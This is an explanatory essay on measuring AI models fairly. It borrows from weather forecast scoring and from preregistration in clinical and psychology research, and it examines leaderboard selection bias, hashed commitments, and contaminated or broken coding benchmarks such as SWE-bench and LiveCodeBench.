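The forecaster's score of 0.22 is about 8% better than the constant forecast's 0.24, since 1 − 0.22/0.24 = 0.083. She could have doubled that advantage, without learning anything new about the weather, by saying 0.6 where she said 0.8. The reliability term would then have been zero and her score would have been 0.20, which is 17% better than the constant forecast.

The same arithmetic works for an AI test if the model states its confidence in each answer before grading. If the twenty forecasts were twenty answers, the model would pass 40% of the items, be overconfident about its better answers, and partly be able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. The pass rate shows only the first of these. But the Brier score of the model's confidence cannot replace the pass rate, because a model that fails every item and gives every answer a 0% chance of passing gets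 a perfect Brier score.

### Scores need a reference

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. In a month when it rains on one day in ten, a constant forecast of 10% scores 0.09. In a month when it rains on half the days, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who scores 0.10 in the dry month and 0.20 in the wet one has gone from worse than the constant forecast to 20% better, even though her raw score is worse in the wet month.

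Meteorologists therefore report a skill score, 1 − S/S_ref, where S is the forecaster's score and S_ref is that of a reference forecast. A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and a negative value is worse than the reference. Two common references are climatology, the historical frequency for that place and time of year, and persistence, the assumption that present conditions will continue. The reference has to be fixed in advance, but in the rain example the 40% frequency was known only afterwards. A forecaster relying on a historical frequency of 30% would have scored 0.25, and the skill against that reference would have been 12%.

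ECMWF uses climatology as the reference in its AI Weather Quest, a real-time contest for machine-learned forecasts of temperature, air pressure and precipitation three and four weeks ahead. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that the center divides historical conditions for each place into five equally frequent categories, or quintiles, using 100 past observations from 20 years. Entrants give a probability for each quintile. The ranked probability score adds up the squared errors of the cumulative probabilities, which penalizes probability placed far from the observed quintile more than probability placed near it.

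Suppose a temperature forecast gives 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% to the quintiles from coldest to warmest, and the week falls in the warmest. The cumulative forecast is 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.70 and 1, and the cumulative observation is 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The score is the sum of the squared differences, 0.01 + 0.0625 + 0.2025 + 0.49 = 0.765. Climatology, with 20% for each quintile, scores 1.20, so the forecast's skill is 1 − 0.765/1.20 = 0.36. If the week had been in the coldest quintile, the skill would have been −0.47.

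An outdated reference can be too easy to beat. If the climate has warmed so much that the five categories now occur with exactly the frequencies in that forecast, someone who issued it every week would have an expected skill of 0.08 without knowing anything about the coming weather. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) reports a temperature skill of 0.07 to 0.10 over 2016–2024 for ECMWF's physics-based model after routine correction. The warming in this example is invented and probably too large for most places, but even a small trend matters when true skill is this low.

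Simple reference forecasts can also perform well. One component of Guan and colleagues' system blends the physics-based forecast with recent observations and climatology. Used alone, it significantly outperformed the routinely corrected forecast on five of the six combinations of variable and lead time.

For pass-or-fail tests, a tester can use an unchanged older model as the reference. If the old model passes 50% of January's items and a new one passes 60%, the new model's skill is (0.60 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 20%. If they pass 35% and 50% of June's items, it is 23%. The new model's raw score has fallen by 10 points because the June items were harder, but its skill relative to the old model has not fallen. The old model's knowledge also goes out of date, which inflates the new model's skill score much as warming inflates a forecaster's. Where the items allow it, it helps to add a second reference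 that needs no knowledge of current events, such as random guessing on multiple-choice questions or a program that copies the answer to the most similar old problem.

### How the AI Weather Quest works

The first competitive year ran from August 14, 2025 to August 12, 2026, in four periods of 13 weeks. Each forecast starts on a Thursday. According to ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts*, teams may use data only up to midnight UTC at the start of that day, must submit by the end of Sunday, and forecast the averages or totals for days 19 to 25 and 26 to 32. ECMWF publishes the scores on day 37. Each team may enter up to three models and should make only minimal changes to them during a period.

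This setup freezes less than the earthquake centers do. ECMWF stores the forecasts, but the teams keep their models, and nobody checks whether a team has altered one. Nobody checks the data limit either, so a team could look at almost four more days of weather before submitting. Neither weakness lets the outcome leak, because submissions close two weeks before the first target week. But a tester who wants to attribute the results to one fixed system needs stricter controls.

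Entrants must also submit every week with the same model to receive an overall score for the period. Without this rule, a team could skip the weeks it expected to be difficult. The rule is strict. Loegel, Talib and colleagues (2026), in *AI Weather Quest at mid-year*, report that only 13 of 60 models qualified for full scoring in the September–November period and 18 of 66 in December–February. ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026) records a discussion of whether to tolerate one missed week. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of a missed week is a model timing out or refusing to answer. The simplest policy is to count these cases as failures, since dropping them would reward a model for failing to answer hard items.

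The contest is difficult. Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Weather Quest*, compared six weather centers' physics-based models over the year before it began, and only two consistently outperformed climatology. Small ensembles were part of the reason. If a center estimates a probability p from M independent ensemble members, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/M) even when the model is otherwise perfect. With ten members, the expected score is 10% worse than with an unlimited number, enough to erase a small advantage over climatology. After an adjustment for ensemble size, the Korean and Japanese models also outperformed climatology for temperature and pressure.

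The number of attempts matters in AI tests too, though there more attempts usually raise the score. A model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The tester therefore has to decide before the test how many attempts to allow and how to combine them.

### Results of the first year

MicroDuet, a model from a team at Microsoft and several universities, led the first two periods. It uses machine learning to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that MicroDuet was significantly better than ECMWF's own routinely corrected version of those forecasts for all three variables at both lead times. The best models that used no physics-based forecast clearly beat that corrected version only for precipitation. Guan and colleagues report that MicroDuet's precipitation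 skill in the first period was only 0.06 to 0.07, while the models of all six weather centers had negative skill.

Winning twice is better evidence of skill than winning once, because the best of 60 entries was probably lucky as well as good. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists the top scorers who presented their work after the March–May period, and they came from other teams. This may reflect the choice of speakers or a missed submission rather than a drop in MicroDuet's skill.

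The number of leading teams' models that beat climatology at both lead times rose from five in the first period to seven in the second, which Talib and colleagues took as a sign that teams were improving their systems. A member of the contest's advisory board later asked how much of the improvement came from new entrants. ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) separates out models that took part in at least 80% of the weeks. The number of these established models with positive skill stayed fairly stable, so most of the growth came from newcomers.

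Skill was also especially high during an episode of ENSO, the irregular warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, and during recent heatwaves. Scoring against climatology corrects for how variable the weather is but not for how predictable it is, so a skill score can rise even when no model has improved. Comparing entrants with an unchanged forecasting model in the same weeks would remove more of this effect. AI benchmarks with a changing set of entrants face the same problem, because a rising average may come from new models, easier items or both. Only models that took every round can help separate these causes.

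ECMWF scores the contest's forecasts against its own reconstruction of the weather. Talib and colleagues acknowledge that this may favor models built like ECMWF's, so the center also compares forecasts with other datasets, though it doesn't use them for the rankings. An AI tester who uses one company's model to grade answers should similarly check a sample with another grader, especially if that company's models are being tested.

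### Why past cases can flatter a model

Meteorologists call a backtest a hindcast. *Learning to forecast* (2022) notes that few forecasting competitions run in real time, and that a 2021 WMO contest for AI forecasts several weeks ahead was not run in real time. Hindcasts take little time and money, but contest organizers cannot easily enforce the cutoff date for data. In *Forecast and Verification times*, a planning discussion for a contest on the weather of 2020, one participant asks how to make it clear that entrants are not using later data.

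Honest entrants can also overstate their skill. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a system on the same 100 pass-or-fail items, and each version has a true pass rate of 50%. Each result has a standard error of 5 points, so if the results were independent, the best version would score about 59% on average. In practice the versions tend to solve the same items, which makes the bias smaller, but it occurs even when no item has leaked into training. Testing the chosen version on a new set of items removes this bias.

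Past data may also be cleaner than anything available at the time. ECMWF's standard historical record, ERA5, is a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather with one fixed system. The operational analyses that forecasters use daily come from changing versions of ECMWF's model. In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model partly on operational analyses but had to start its test forecasts from ERA5. It scored slightly below a sister model trained only on ERA5, which they attribute to the mismatch. A similar mismatch arises when a tester uses last year's exam with its wording and answer key corrected, because future exams will arrive with their errors uncorrected.

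The choice of test years matters too. Schloer and colleagues tested their model on 2007–2011 but trained it on the years before and after. They point out that the model could therefore learn about the climate after the test period, which no real forecaster can do.

The measured gap between hindcasts and real-time forecasts varies. *SubseasonalClimateUSA* (2021) ran a simple corrected model on the dates of a real-time contest that had already ended. For temperature five to six weeks ahead, the model improved on the reference by 9.26%, compared with 8.47% for the best actual entrant. But its developers made their choices after the contest, and it is unclear how much that helped. Hindcasts more clearly overstated the skill of the hybrid earthquake models from California, whose large gains on past earthquakes disappeared on new ones.

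Guan and colleagues' results are more encouraging. In hindcasts for 2016–2024, their correction roughly tripled the precipitation skill of ECMWF's raw forecasts, from 0.023 to about 0.07. In real time, MicroDuet reached 0.06 to 0.07. The comparison is loose, because MicroDuet combines two corrected forecasts and the real-time figures cover a single season, but there is no sign that skill collapsed in real time. The researchers had retrained the system for each past day using only data that would have been available then, which probably helped. A careful hindcast can give a good estimate of real-time skill, but researchers need real-time forecasts to confirm it.

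### Judging only the dramatic cases

When people judge forecasters by asking who predicted a disaster, they reward exaggeration. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a severe storm in each of 100 weeks, and ten storms occur. An honest forecaster says 10% every week and an alarmist says 90%. Over all 100 weeks, the honest forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.73, where lower is better. In the ten weeks with storms, the honest forecaster scores 0.81 and the alarmist 0.01.

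The Brier score is proper (forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe) only if the tester does not use the outcome to choose the cases. If the tester scores only the days when a storm occurred, a forecaster who gave a storm probability q always receives a penalty of (1 − q)², so the best report is 100% whatever the forecaster believes. Meteorologists call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

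Guan and colleagues scored their forecasts around floods listed in a disaster database and found that their correction raised skill by 76 to 92%. A system that predicted extreme rain more often could also do well on such a list, although the scored regions were large enough to include places without extreme rain, which limits this advantage. Their results for all weeks of 2016–2024 are stronger evidence, because the correction produced better forecasts of extreme precipitation than the routine correction in 96% of grid cells.

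Schloer and colleagues give a similar example with a better safeguard. In January 2009, the circling winds high above the Arctic broke down, an event called a sudden stratospheric warming. Half of their model's ensemble members predicted it from 13 January, while none of the members of ECMWF's physics-based model did. They also counted the warmings in all the winter hindcasts and found 112 from their model and 98 from ECMWF's, so their model was not just predicting warmings far more often.

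Pass-or-fail tests have this flaw when every item has the same kind of answer. If every program in a security test contains a vulnerability, a model that reports a vulnerability in everything may pass every item. The test's designer therefore has to include some programs without vulnerabilities beforehand. The same bias arises when people judge a model by a few famous successes without counting its failed attempts.

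### Many scores, few independent cases

The Quest's global grid has roughly 29,000 points, so one 13-week period yields about 377,000 pressure scores for each lead time. Most of these scores nearly repeat one another, because a high-pressure system covers many neighboring grid points and the patterns that make the weather predictable three weeks ahead can last for weeks. The five years that Schloer and colleagues held back contained only four sudden stratospheric warmings, which they consider too few for robust conclusions about the individual events.

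For items that come in groups of equal size, the loss of information has a simple formula. If n items form groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent items. Take a pass-or-fail test with 200 questions, ten from each of 20 documents, and a correlation of 0.3. The effective number is 200/3.7, or about 54. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 6.8 points and not the 3.5 that a tester would calculate from 200 independent questions.

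One remedy is to resample whole groups when estimating the margin of error. Schloer and colleagues did this for their 29 weeks of Quest forecasts by drawing forecast dates at random with replacement 1,000 times. This kept all the grid points for a date together, which accounts for correlation across the map but not between successive weeks, so their intervals may still be somewhat too narrow.

Comparing two models on the same cases also helps, because both are scored on the same easy and hard weeks. Talib and colleagues paired the weekly scores of each machine-learned model with those of ECMWF's physics-based model. When items are marked pass or fail, the comparison depends only on the items that one model passes and the other fails. If two models agree on 180 of 200 items, the remaining 20 determine which scores higher, and those 20 may come from three or four documents.

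Resampling a test's results cannot show how a model would perform in conditions that never occurred during the test. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that a single year of forecasts is not enough to assess a model fully at this range, because its skill comes largely from events that happen only a few times a year. Similarly, a model's result on one year's olympiad depends partly on which topics the committee chose that year, and adding more graders or attempts does not change that.

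## What does preregistration add to a split by date?

A model cannot have memorized items written after its training cutoff, but evaluators can still pick the result they like. After seeing the scores, they can reword the prompt, give the model a search tool, count the best of five attempts instead of the first, drop the items that timed out, or report only the topics on which the model did well. Each choice may be defensible by itself, but readers of the report can't tell whether the evaluators made it before or after seeing its effect.

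Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares them on ten separate topics, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one "significant" difference is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the evaluator reports only a topic that shows such a difference, the result is meaningless even though the test items are uncontaminated.

Preregistration addresses this problem by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they see the data. The earthquake testing centers do much the same when they fix their grid and tests in advance. Medicine and psychology have the most experience with preregistration.

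### Registered trials and Registered Reports

A 1997 US law first required researchers to register certain drug trials, and the registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication by 2005 (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*). Researchers who register a trial must name its primary outcome, the measurement they will use to judge whether the treatment worked.

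*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were preregistered, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, all of which were preregistered, only 2 (8%) did.

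Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If their investigators had been free to present that as the main result, the reported success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000. This doesn't prove that earlier investigators chose their main results this way, but 7 of the 30 earlier publications did not name a primary outcome.

Kaplan and Irvin say that they cannot show from their data that registration caused the drop. Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute took a direct part in most of the later trials. The outcomes measured also changed. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery rather than deaths or illnesses such as strokes,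 compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. This change does not explain the drop, because among trials that counted deaths or illnesses, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards.

Registered Reports, which psychology journals introduced in 2013, go further than registration. Reviewers assess the question, methods and analysis plan before the researchers collect data, and the journal then commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. More than 300 journals now offer the format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared how often a paper's results supported its first hypothesis in all 71 Registered Reports they could find in psychology and in a random sample of 152 ordinary papers.

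*Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. It covered ordinary preregistration, where usually nobody reviews the plan, and excluded Registered Reports. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. The registry's administrators review every plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and let nobody alter or withdraw a plan once testing has begun.

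| Comparison | Form of registration | Positive results with registration | Positive results without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin, heart trials | Compulsory public registry | 8% | 57% |
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | Registered Reports | 44% | 96% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues, psychology | Voluntary, usually without review | about 68% | about 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt, parapsychology | Reviewed and locked plans | 16% | 47% |

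None of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to registration. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors may choose Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, because they know the journal will publish a negative result, and that the format may attract unusually careful researchers. Replications are not the main reason for the gap in psychology. When Scheel and colleagues excluded direct replications, the figures were 50% and 96%.

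Parapsychology is a useful test case because the effects probably do not exist. If so, about 5% of hypotheses should pass the usual significance test by chance, and the registered studies came much closer to that rate than the unregistered ones. But of the 53 confirmatory studies in the registry, eight had not reported results and researchers had abandoned five.

The table suggests that registration works better when someone reviews the plan, though four comparisons from different fields can't establish this. The preregistered studies that van den Akker and colleagues compared had larger samples, which detect real effects more often. This could have hidden a fall in false positives, which is another possible explanation for their null result.

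### Vague plans and broken plans

Many registered plans are too vague to restrict anyone. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that, in a sample of early COVID-19 research, registry entries specified both how and when researchers would measure the primary outcome for only 71 of 162 outcomes. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined 38 early preregistrations from the journal *Psychological Science* and excluded 11 because the plan lacked basic details or its final version could not be identified. Of the remaining 27 studies, 2 followed their plan completely and 24 departed from it in at least one way that the researchers had not fully disclosed. The most common undisclosed changes were to the statistical analysis and the rules for excluding data, both of which an AI evaluator can also easily change.

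Medical researchers often change even the primary outcome after registering a study. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined the results of 70 articles and estimated that the published primary outcomes differ from the registered ones in 29% to 37% of studies. Many of the articles did not record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so the share of undisclosed changes is unknown.

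The changes tend to make the treatment look better. In *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found changed primary outcomes in 130 of 389 trials, and these trials reported effects 16% larger on average than the others. The estimate is fragile, since it fell to 4% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded trials with more than two treatment groups.

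Journals have not reliably enforced the plans. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked 67 trials from five leading medical journals against their plans and found undeclared discrepancies in 58. The trial reports contained an average of 5.4 undeclared new outcomes each. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 letters, and two journals rejected every letter they received.

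Goldacre and colleagues did not count a change as misreporting if the authors declared it. This is sensible because, as *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues, strictly following a faulty plan can itself produce invalid conclusions. The frozen bug in one of Italy's earthquake models showed this. An evaluator who discovers a broken answer key should fix it, disclose the fix, and report the scores before and after.

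### The best of 27 variants

AI developers can choose among models as well as among analyses. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena, users enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into a score similar to a chess rating. A provider could test variants privately and withhold the scores of those it didn't release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten private models from Google over three months.

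Suppose a developer has 27 equally good variants and measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is about what a test of 1,100 items gives at a pass rate of 50%. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors, or about 3 points, above the true value. The average excess is 0.8 points with 2 variants, 2.3 with 10, and 3.8 with 100.

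If the variants answer the same items, their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. With correlation ρ, the bias is 3√(1 − ρ) points, or 2.1 points for ρ = 0.5. The variants' true scores may also differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points as well, and the errors are independent, the winner will appear about 4.2 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead will be real. As with weather hindcasts, a fresh test of the winner removes the bias.

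Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena with two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a provider that can hide the lower score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 21 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, the higher of two identical copies' scores will be about 6 points too high on average.

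LMArena estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says this gain disappears as new users vote. It rejects the larger gains in Singh and colleagues' simulation because they depend on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. The criticism is fair, and Singh and colleagues' own figures are hard to reconcile. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

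However, new votes remove the bias only gradually. LMArena planned to stop calling a score "provisional" after 2,000 new votes. If 3,000 old votes stay in the calculation, roughly three fifths of the 11-point bias would remain at that stage. Those 6 or 7 points could still change a model's rank where scores are close.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena answers that it published its policy in March 2024 and that any provider may use the option. The April 2026 version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets providers test several anonymous variants and withdraw them, and Arena reports the results privately. Arena labels a released model's score preliminary until enough people have voted since the release. This reduces the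 bias, but the leaderboard still shows the winner's score without the scores of the variants it beat.

Private testing also supplies training data. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that the result may not carry over to human voters, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge. The result still shows that a model can gain from familiarity with the kind of prompt people enter, even when each new prompt postdates its training.

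### What to fix in advance

A registration for a model evaluation has to specify at least eight things. The table lists each one with an example of what an evaluator could do after seeing the scores if it were left unspecified.

| Item | What the registration states | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact identifier and settings | Substituting a specially tuned variant |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, and the software that runs the model and collects its answers | Rewording the prompt until the score rises |
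| Budget | Attempts per item, limits on time and tokens, and how to combine attempts | Presenting the best of five attempts as a single attempt |
| Eligibility rule | Which dated items count for which model | Moving the start date to leave out a hard month |
| Metric | Scoring formula, grader and reference model | Choosing the score on which a favored model leads |
| Exclusions | Treatment of refusals, timeouts and faulty items | Dropping failures as technical errors |
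| Comparisons | Models and topics to compare, and which comparison is the main one | Reporting one topic out of ten |
| Stopping date | The last day of testing or the final number of items | Stopping while a favored model is ahead |

Llama 4 shows why the version matters. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

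The stopping date is easy to overlook when new items arrive every week. An evaluator who compares two equally good models at five evenly spaced points, and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, will find such a difference about 14% of the time.

The evaluator also has to promise to publish every registered run, because a complete plan for each of 27 variants is little help if 26 of the results stay private. The evaluator can still run other analyses if it labels them as unplanned. The full protocol needs more detail, such as who repairs a faulty item.

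### What a published hash proves

Evaluators can publish their rules in advance, but publishing the test items would spoil the test. They can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file of items, which commits them to the file without revealing it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The function is designed so that nobody can feasibly construct two files with the same hash.

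The evaluator computes a hash of the test set and publishes it somewhere with a trustworthy date, such as a public registry. After the test, the evaluator releases the test set, and anyone can check its hash against the published one. A match proves that the test set existed in this exact form when the hash was published. The same method works for an analysis plan or for a model's answers to questions about future events.

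An outsider can work out the contents of a short or predictable file from its hash. If the file contains only a forecast in whole percentages, for example, they can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, then releasing the string with the file.

A hash shows only the latest date the test items could have been written. They may be years older, and a model may have trained on them, so a hash can't show that a test is clean. It also doesn't show whether the plan was good or whether the evaluator followed it. Nor does it show which model ran on a company's servers, because an evaluator can hash the weights of an open model but not a hosted one.

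A hash also doesn't prove that the evaluator made only one commitment. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers. Someone could publish a hash for each set in scattered places, wait for the outcomes, and reveal only the set with ten correct answers. Evaluators can guard against this by listing all their commitments in one public registry entry and agreeing to reveal every one.

### A partly preregistered audit

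Zhang and Stadie preregistered parts of their 2026 work on leaked forecasting outcomes. Before they trained the full twin models, they ran a pilot at a tenth of the size that had to meet five preset conditions. They also registered the rule they used to choose GPT-5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro as the clean control model for Qwen3.5. Without such a rule, they could have tried several controls and kept the one that gave the result they preferred. The choice affected the estimate of inflation, which was higher with the poorly matched GPT-3.5-Turbo.

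Zhang and Stadie also reported that the detector based on the covariance between forecasts and their errors failed a stability requirement they had set beforehand. In the GPT-5.5 analysis, they recorded a departure from the plan, so readers can see that the larger of the two results came from the unplanned analysis. The planned comparison gave a jump of 0.078 at the model's cutoff, and a later version, limited to forecast horizons of 10 to 75 days, gave 0.108.

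Registration did not guarantee that GPT-5 was a suitable control. In a revision of the paper, Zhang and Stadie checked whether the performance of GPT-5 and Qwen3.5 changed in parallel over a period in which both were clean, and GPT-5 failed the check. They argue that their finding of no significant leakage in Qwen3.5 still holds if the mismatch ran in the same direction at the date they tested.

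## Do regularly refreshed benchmarks stay clean and comparable?

Registered rules and reliable dates do not help much if the test items are faulty. OpenAI had this problem twice in 2026 with static benchmarks, when it gave up a well-known programming benchmark and then withdrew its support for the replacement. Refreshed benchmarks reduce contamination, but they stay clean only as long as someone keeps adding new items, and each batch can be easier or harder than the last.

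### Two static benchmarks that failed

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or requested feature and the code from before the change, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

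One reason was contamination. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reproduced all or much of the original human-written fix for at least one task. OpenAI gives examples rather than a count, so this evidence does not show how much contamination had raised scores.

The other reason was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that were not in the task description, such as the name of an internal function. In another 26, they checked for additional features that the description did not specify. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for a strong model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of it.

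The two problems make each other worse. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled that the parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django. A model not trained on the later code would be unlikely to add it. In the formula for inflation, c(q − p), such a test pushes p toward zero while an exposed model can still pass, so the same leak inflates the score more.

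The best score was 80.9% when OpenAI published its audit, but scores still kept rising, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% by September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That means it failed 15 of the 500 tasks, so if Vals AI used the original tests, the model passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had judged extremely difficult or impossible. Newer models may be better at guessing what a project's tests expect, but memory of the original fixes probably helped too.

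OpenAI had found fewer and milder signs of memorization in SWE-Bench Pro and recommended it instead. The next day, the post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature, and one passed only if the model left a bug in place.

OpenAI came to a similar view in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published on July 8, 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of those broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody reviewed the tasks the filter hadn't flagged. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those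 had tests so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

The choice of benchmark also affected rankings. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents in mid-June because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. With the replacement benchmark, an agent using GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one using Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73.

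In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) criticizes OpenAI for not publishing its verdict on each task. Without those verdicts, others cannot recalculate old scores on the sound tasks alone.

### Where new items come from

A refreshed benchmark needs a steady supply of new problems, a reliable date for each, and an easy way to grade the answers. Programming contests provide all three. LiveCodeBench takes problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records when each contest took place, according to systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench*. An evaluator can then select the problems published after a model's training cutoff.

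Other benchmarks use different sources. *LiveBench* introduced a test built from recent information sources, with answers that a program can check. UK Government BEIS's *LiveBench* page lists six categories: mathematics, reasoning, data analysis, language, coding and instruction following. SWE-rebench, from the cloud company Nebius, and SWE-bench-Live (2025) collect recent changes to open-source software, much as SWE-bench did. MathArena tests models on new mathematics contests soon after they take place. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds questions from facts that have changed.

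| Benchmark | When new items arrive | Which items count as clean | Grading | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Irregularly, in six releases so far | Contests after the training cutoff, if the evaluator selects them | Hidden tests | 1,055 problems, the newest from April 2025 |
| LiveBench | Full replacement every six months | The newest questions, which stay unpublished for a time | Comparison with a known answer | Six categories |
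| AntiLeakBench | Whenever someone reruns the program | Facts that changed after the training cutoff | Text match or multiple choice | Depends on the period chosen |
| SWE-rebench | Monthly, then in larger batches from spring 2026 | Tasks created after the model's release | The project's tests, five runs per model | 860 tasks by June 2026 |
| SWE-bench-Live | Monthly, according to its plan | Tasks from a chosen range of dates | The project's tests | 1,565 tasks by June 2025 |
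| MathArena | After each contest | Contests held after the model's release | Answer matching, or human graders for proofs | Set by the contest, often 30 problems or fewer |

AntiLeakBench uses the strictest definition of new material. Wu and colleagues argue that a recently published exam question may repeat an old one, so its date alone is weak evidence that it is new. Their program searches Wikidata, a public database of facts, for entries that changed after a model's cutoff. In July 2023, for example, Lionel Messi's team changed to Inter Miami. The program fills in a question template ("What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?") and adds a Wikipedia article from after the change. It skips facts that changed and then changed back. In the multiple-choice version, one wrong option is the outdated answer, so the evaluator can see whether the model relied on old knowledge instead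 of the article.

Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they call it strictly contamination-free. Messi announced his move in June 2023, more than a month before the date in Wikidata, so a model with a cutoff at the end of June could have read about it. The method also suits only simple factual questions because, as Wu and colleagues explain, it is much harder to identify exactly what knowledge a programming or summarization item requires.

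### A live benchmark can stop

LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth. But systems-analysis.ru found no later release in the official repository as of July 10, 2026, when the newest problems were 15 months old. LiveCodeBench is now a static benchmark for any model with a training cutoff after April 2025.

People still used LiveCodeBench as if it were current. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first, with 90.5% on September 1, 2026. That model's cutoff is June 2026, so the whole test had been public for at least 14 months before training ended. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark because the leading models had become too hard to tell apart. The score may be close to Fable 5.1's real ability on such problems, but the benchmark's "live" label is not evidence that it is.

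Even while a benchmark is growing, its total score mixes old and new items. The fifth release of LiveCodeBench ended in January 2025 with 880 problems, and the sixth added 175. For a model with a cutoff of January 2025, about 83% of the problems in the sixth release are therefore too old to count. An evaluator has to apply the date filter and report the window, because the score alone does not show which dates it covers.

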